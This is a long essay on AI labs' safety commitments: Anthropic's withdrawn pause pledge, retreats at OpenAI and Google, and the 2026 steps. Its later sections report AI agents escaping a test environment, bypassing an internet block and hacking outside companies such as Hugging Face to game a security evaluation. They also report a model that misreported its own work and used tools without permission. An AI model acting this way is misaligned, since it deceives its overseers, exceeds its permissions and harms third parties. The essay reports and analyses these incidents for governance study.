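Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights. It could release the model only if experts had tried to get dangerous help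 from it and failed.

The policy committed Anthropic, in bold type, to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safeguards. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. A footnote stated that the dangers of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. The policy envisaged loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause commitment was perhaps its most notable aspect.

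Anthropic's board could always amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* widened the exception from rogue states to any developer that passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk, but it would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) nevertheless said the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

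With the same update, Anthropic disclosed where it had fallen short of the first version, and its policy page still lists the failures (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step, and in one area the tests had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that these failures had posed minimal risk at most. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, according to Anthropic, the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

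Two smaller withdrawals followed in 2025. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised to define the tests for each level before the company trained models at the level below. In March, version 2.1 dropped that promise because dangerous capabilities did not emerge in distinct levels. In May, version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

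### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pause commitment. The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

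Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The requirements at the highest levels might also be impossible to meet. RAND, a research organisation, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says that nobody can currently achieve it.

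Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0. In the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The company would then have needed to protect its weights against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do so in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Karnofsky did not think this would be worth it, arguing that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

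Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold has severe consequences, people have a strong incentive to find that it has not. A possible example came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was one of the thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one. This fits Karnofsky's point about incentives, but it also fits the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the threshold because it was about to cross it. However, staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, so this one model cannot have prompted the whole rewrite.

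The old policy changed Anthropic's behaviour while its demands were manageable. Karnofsky credits it with the company's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. These defences needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. It then withdrew the pause commitment because it expected the cost to be enormous at higher levels, which it had not yet reached. The collapse threshold in this case was therefore a forecast cost.

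Blurred thresholds are a weaker reason for the withdrawal, since they justify better tests or wider safety margins, and Anthropic had already shown with ASL-3 that it could act as a precaution without knowing for sure that a threshold had been crossed. The expected cost of the higher levels, with no sign that rivals would bear it too, is a much stronger reason to doubt that the company would have kept its word.

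### What took the promise's place

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and added two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. The report also covers models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of non-binding goals, such as research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards these goals, and by April 2026 it reported having met two.

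Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) point out that in all other cases Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They still consider the reports a real gain, since no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

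Under the new policy, Anthropic will also delay development in two situations if it cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that the model is safe, and Anthropic must then at least match them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

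Williams and Freund point out that the new policy changes where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both versions make its safeguards depend on other companies, but the starting point matters because Anthropic often can't tell what its rivals are doing, as it acknowledges in the policy.

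Suppose that Anthropic has no clear lead and can establish the state of its rivals' safeguards only three times in ten. If the rivals are careful, the old rule keeps Anthropic's safeguards strong every time, while the new rule does so three times in ten. If the rivals are careless, the old rule still keeps Anthropic's safeguards strong at least seven times in ten, because Anthropic cannot invoke the exception without evidence, while the new rule never does. When Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, the old rule requires strong safeguards and the new rule lets it go ahead without them. For recovery, rivals would therefore have to be careful and also prove it to Anthropic.

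Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restored a little of the old language. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews. Version 3.4, from July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this only describes an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. The same version narrowed the group of employees entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

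Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting, but told TIME magazine that giving up fixed thresholds might let danger rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. A pause commitment gave outsiders a specific event to watch for. One reply to Karnofsky's post pointed to a partial substitute in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies will proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, though each company makes that determination itself.

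### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The dispute is about the withdrawal, since neither side points to a model that Anthropic trained when its policy required a pause. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset at losing what had seemed like "hard commitments", and stressed that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the policy seem firmer than it was, and wishes it had not done so. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied making a U-turn and told TIME that it made no sense to bind Anthropic alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

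Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Odysseus to the mast. Private conversations are hard to verify, but one exchange was public. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the relevant sentence in bold and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger now says he was describing the policy's conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. He also says he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, which is now very unlikely.

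Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, collected these statements. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when deciding where to work and whether to support the company. He argues that Anthropic had benefited from this reliance, and that breaking the promises made future coordination between labs and governments harder. He still thanks the company for admitting the change in advance, which he considers much better than breaking the policy silently later. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

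The two sides disagree less about the decision than about responsibility for it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should answer for it even when breaking them is right. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes much of this. He says the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. But he knows of no moment when the company secretly decided the commitments were optional. No version had explained what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

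Williams and Freund take a position in between. They agree that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pause commitment was binding, and they see why some now doubt its new promises. But they never thought a pause was likely. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. They prefer the open withdrawal, although their first reaction to it was rather negative.

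The 2024 exception gives Anthropic only a limited defence. It shows that the pledge had been conditional for 16 months before the company dropped it. But the exception applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. Instead, the company used its ordinary power to amend the policy. Anyone who joined or backed Anthropic in the policy's first year, before October 2024, had relied on a text with a much narrower exception. Anthropic therefore stayed within its written rules but let down people who had believed what its staff told them. Much of the testimony in its defence comes from people with a financial interest in the company, as another reply to Karnofsky complained.

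How much observers should trust Anthropic now depends heavily on how they classify the episode. Several critics see it as the second of its kind, because employees had earlier given people the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, an observer starts with a 70% belief that a lab is committed. If both episodes count as broken hard promises, that belief falls to about 5%. If only the pause commitment counts, it falls to 25%. An observer who regards both as honest revisions may not change it.

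### Retreats at OpenAI and Google

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The work was to take four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20%. OpenAI did not announce that the promise had ended.

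This pledge was hard to check from the start because it did not say how quickly the team would get its share, and only the company knew how much computing power it had or where it went. Levine's reputation trap is most plausible for promises like this, because a lab that kept one would have trouble proving it.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, originally barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards. In April 2025, the company made this commitment depend partly on its competitors by adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and checking that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain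 more protective than the other developer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had used the clause by July 2026.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The executives who explained the new principles cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. The same day, Google DeepMind revised its safety framework. It now described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them would depend partly on whether others did. Anthropic took a very similar approach a year later.

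Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer to a breach. In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety testing of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon opened it to the general public, but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, until 16 April. That first card contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google argued that the release was experimental and that it would publish fuller documentation when the model was generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments.

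Google published the model card three weeks late and later released a longer report, so the delay did little lasting damage to the record. The excuse may matter more, because if a company can call a model experimental while millions of people use it, it can postpone its safety reports indefinitely without admitting a breach.

### How well companies kept the pledges of 2023 and 2024

These cases attracted attention, so they may not reflect how companies usually behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a broader picture by scoring 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above 50%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

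A zero here means that the company disclosed nothing that earned points under the scheme. It may still guard its weights well, and it has some reason to keep its defences secret from potential thieves. The study also measured each company only once, so its low scores do not show whether conduct had worsened since 2023. Some companies may never have done what they promised, in which case hysteresis would not apply because they would have no earlier state of compliance to return to.

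The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required signatories to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Most of the leading American companies did, though some published only around the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu AI, still had none well over a year after the deadline. Neither had announced that it was abandoning the promise, and neither seems to have suffered much for breaking it.

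The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the index, it used 37 indicators to gather evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, then asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Anthropic still got the highest overall grade, a C+, partly because its framework was the most detailed.

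That grade helps balance the attention Anthropic has received. Only companies that make specific promises can be caught retreating from them, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all got an F, had promised much less or nothing. The index relies mainly on public documents and on the judgement of its reviewers, who could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. Its finding about pause pledges also groups together quite different changes, since OpenAI added an exception with several conditions, while Anthropic removed the commitment.

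### Did retreat spread from lab to lab?

The labs' adoption of safety frameworks suggests that they influence one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, and Anthropic says its example encouraged them. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, which may be part of the reason. If labs do follow one another in making commitments, they could also follow a lab that withdraws one.

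Anthropic's withdrawal in February 2026 did not prompt the changes at Google and OpenAI, because Google had made some of its safeguards depend on rivals a year earlier and OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier. Anthropic's exception of October 2024 came before both, so Google and OpenAI could have taken the idea from there. They could equally have taken it from METR, which had suggested in 2023 that companies write such flexibility into their policies, in case careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. If the labs all drew on METR's suggestion, their clauses would be similar even if none had reacted to another.

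Anthropic's account of its decision also contains little sign of a direct reaction to other labs' retreats. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and Karnofsky presented the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. But Anthropic's expectations of rivals and governments had changed. Karnofsky doubted that such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long, and he believed some close competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. A lab with these expectations can give up its pledge before any rival acts, as in the earlier example, where declining confidence in rivals was enough.

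Shared pressures explain much of the rest. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, two weeks before Google's two changes, and the prospect of federal safety rules faded over the following year. The labs were also competing for the same customers and investors throughout. According to the Future of Life Institute, the same four companies gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and all four could seek defence contracts. Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024 and Anthropic widened its exception that October, both before Trump returned to office.

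To tell whether labs retreated because their rivals did or because they all faced the same pressures, a researcher would need labs that faced the same politics and markets but did not see their rivals retreat, as Schmidt compared members of an abandoned treaty with similar non-members. No such labs exist. Every frontier company in the United States could read its competitors' policies on the day they appeared. Companies in China and Europe work under different governments, and those in the index had no published frameworks to weaken. Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that others might use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The best evidence of that would be a later retreat that cited the change. The index includes a reviewer's opinion that the damage has spread, but it doesn't include a retreat of that kind.

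The evidence therefore favours shared pressure as the main explanation, with some borrowing of language and a good deal of anticipation. Even so, the retreats may have made later ones more likely to spread between labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have policies that let them respond to weaker safeguards elsewhere, so a lab can follow a careless rival without breaking its word. In the coordination model, this increases the peer effect, s, and therefore widens the gap between the collapse and return thresholds, which equals s. Labs that retreated for separate reasons may now have to wait for one another before they can restore their commitments.

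## Have the labs' new commitments of 2026 been believed?

Between June and November 2026, AI companies made several new safety promises and twice held back a model they had planned to train or release. This is the first real chance to see whether labs return to commitments they have dropped. Some of the caution returned, but mostly under new, looser terms.

| Step | Cost to the companies | Who can check it | Relation to what they had dropped |
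|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a way to pause, 4 June | Almost none | Nothing to check | Asks for a joint pause in place of a lone one |
| Statement by lab employees, July | Almost none | Nothing to check | Asks governments for help and binds no company |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September | Some secrecy and staff time | The evaluators | Adds outside checks, with no promise to stop |
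| OpenAI's cancelled release, 28 September | One model, due in October | Anyone can see that it did not appear, but OpenAI ran the tests | Does what the old pledge asked, without restoring it |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Little for labs that already had such controls | Auditors who report to the company's own board | Offers audits, with no limits on models |
| Anthropic's training delay, 30 November | At least six weeks of pretraining | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Resembles the old pause, without a published trigger |

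### Asking for a slowdown that binds everyone

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The call was consistent with Anthropic's February objection to pausing alone, but it committed Anthropic to nothing if no such mechanism was ever built. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) described the call as a "quasi-doomer revival", and treated the growing ties between AI developers and US national security agencies as the greater concern.

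In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

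The statement commits no company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. He hoped they would start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government. Common knowledge matters in the coordination model, where labs that have all dropped a pledge may be able to resume it only together. Each lab can see from the names that senior people at its rivals share its worry, but not whether those rivals would act on it. The signatories wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

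### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. The rest of the plan, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on others. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work by the end of November.

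Anthropic had previously committed to pause if its safeguards fell short, but outsiders had little way to tell whether they did. Embedded evaluators can see much more, but they can only hold Anthropic to the commitments it has at the time, and Anthropic did not restore the promise to pause when they arrived.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors, and that the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

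Much of the objection is about money. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply to join them, and the money to match those salaries would come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

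That last point is correct while the arrangement is voluntary, and Amodei partly concedes it by asking governments to require the same of other companies. In November he proposed a law that would make every frontier company admit evaluators. He and Karpf therefore both want the law to require outside checks, and disagree mainly about how much the industry should shape that law.

It is too early to say whether the evaluators will be captured. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people shortened their forecasts in response, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic might have withheld such an alarming finding, though it might also have expected investors to like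 the finding.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous one in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

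Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer giving up a release over safety. OpenAI's framework required this kind of restraint before the company added its exception in April 2025. But OpenAI described the cancellation as a judgement about one model's reliability, and the exception remains in place.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a real but probably modest cost for OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It therefore had plenty to sell. Customers also have little use for an assistant that misreports its own work, so commercial interest and safety both favored cancelling. It would be harder to cancel a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

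The day after the cancellation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts this alongside Altman's announcement that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The cancellation could be a sign that OpenAI had learned from its mistake, or it could be what any company would do with such a story about to appear.

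### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Amodei. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term for it.

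Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems.
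2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open turning these measures into law later, but creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty under the accord.

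Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord doesn't oblige companies to hold back a dangerous model in any of its four layers. But it goes further on outside audits and board oversight, and it covers xAI, which had promised much less than Anthropic or OpenAI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. It adds that existing controls don't always work, since the OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

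The signatories and the government also disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, treated the work as finished. If the government takes Sacks's view, the accord could make stronger commitments less likely, because companies could point to it whenever anyone asked for more.

### A training run put off until January

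Amodei announced the most substantial step on 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, so it delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

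The company also paused model launches, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

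This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that anyone could then read in advance what would trigger a pause. In 2026, Amodei announced the higher standard and the delay together, after the company had settled on both, and Anthropic will decide in January whether it has met the standard. A lab can act cautiously in this way for years and outsiders still may not be able to predict when it will do so again.

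Amodei did not present the delay as a return to the old policy. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that AI has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a promise of a sort but depends entirely on the company's own beliefs.

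### How much did Anthropic give up?

Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate is short because Anthropic has delayed one training run while its other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, which will benefit the run that starts in January.

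One figure measures a gap in Anthropic's training schedule, and the other measures the time that the world gains. They are connected, because if Anthropic's research loses only a few days, the company has probably given up much less than six weeks of its lead.

The waiting period may matter more, provided that Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They say the effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the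 second is not independent support for the first. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait in Anthropic's experiment.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and that the only safe course is to stop the car.

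How much a lab loses by delaying also determines how much trust the delay should restore. The observer in the earlier example of Bayes' rule thinks there is a 25% chance that a lab is committed after it breaks one hard promise. Suppose that committed labs would make such a delay 60% of the time. If they would lose little by it, opportunists might make it 40% of the time for the good publicity, and the observer's belief should rise only to 33%. If they would lose so much that only 10% of opportunists would make it, the belief should rise to 67%. These rates are assumptions, but they show why the argument over days and weeks matters even to someone who cares only about Anthropic's honesty. The experiments on amends also suggest that a sacrifice has to reach a certain size to restore trust.

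Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, and other news may have moved the price. Still, Karnofsky had argued in February that pausing alone would help Anthropic's rivals raise money, and the short delay had no obvious effect of that kind. The delay also came after Anthropic had raised its own money, when slowing down probably cost less than it would have a month earlier. Karpf had remarked in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

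### Who believed it

There seems to be no opinion poll on whether people trust these promises, so the evidence comes from commentators, forecasters and readers of specialist websites. Few of them are neutral, and several have argued about Anthropic for years.

In the replies to StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether anybody could tell if the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to move its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would expose it if it were false. A third thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice its remaining trust for so small a gain, unless superintelligence was only months away. That exception would make the company's word least reliable when the stakes were highest. Embedded evaluators could establish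 whether the move was already planned, if Anthropic lets them see its training schedule and publish what they find.

The most popular reply defended Anthropic. The commenter pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and explained why it would not stop alone. If there were an 80% chance of things going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with somebody else, stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points, unless Anthropic's restraint made others more careful. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the gap between the two figures, which nobody can measure and which Anthropic's staff have an incentive to overestimate.

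In April, Zvi Mowshowitz promised to admit error after a long and costly pause, and the delay is the first event that might oblige him to do so. Two days after the announcement, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from going further and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause. But he called the standard that Anthropic wants its rivals to meet "woefully inadequate". By his April terms, a six-week delay to one stage of training is hardly an extended pause, and if Lifland's estimate is right, it was not very costly either. A delay lasting well into 2027 would be a much better test.

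Mowshowitz also wrote in April that he had far more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. The cancelled release and the delayed training run are both such stands. Observers can give a lab credit for what it has already done without trusting its promises. If promises have lost much of their value, labs would likely rely more on visible acts. But they might equally prefer acts because an act doesn't commit them to doing the same next time.

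A prediction market gives a rough measure of how far belief in the promises had fallen. Evan Hubinger had predicted that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, and Oliver Habryka set up a market on the question. By April, after Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, Mowshowitz reported that traders put the chance at about 0%. The November delay does not clearly prove them wrong, because Amodei described it as the company's choice rather than something an existing commitment had forced.

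### Repaired trust or greater danger?

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for the slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Nobody involved has claimed that the labs slowed down because they trusted one another again.

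The timing supports this account. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies to score better on a security evaluation. Axios reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The accord's clause on models that hack came after these disclosures. OpenAI cancelled its model because of bad test results, and Anthropic announced its delay less than a month after METR's report on its acceleration.

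Amodei also argues that extra time is more valuable than it used to be. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. If he is right, a lab could reasonably have refused to slow down in February and then agreed to do so in November without changing its mind about its rivals.

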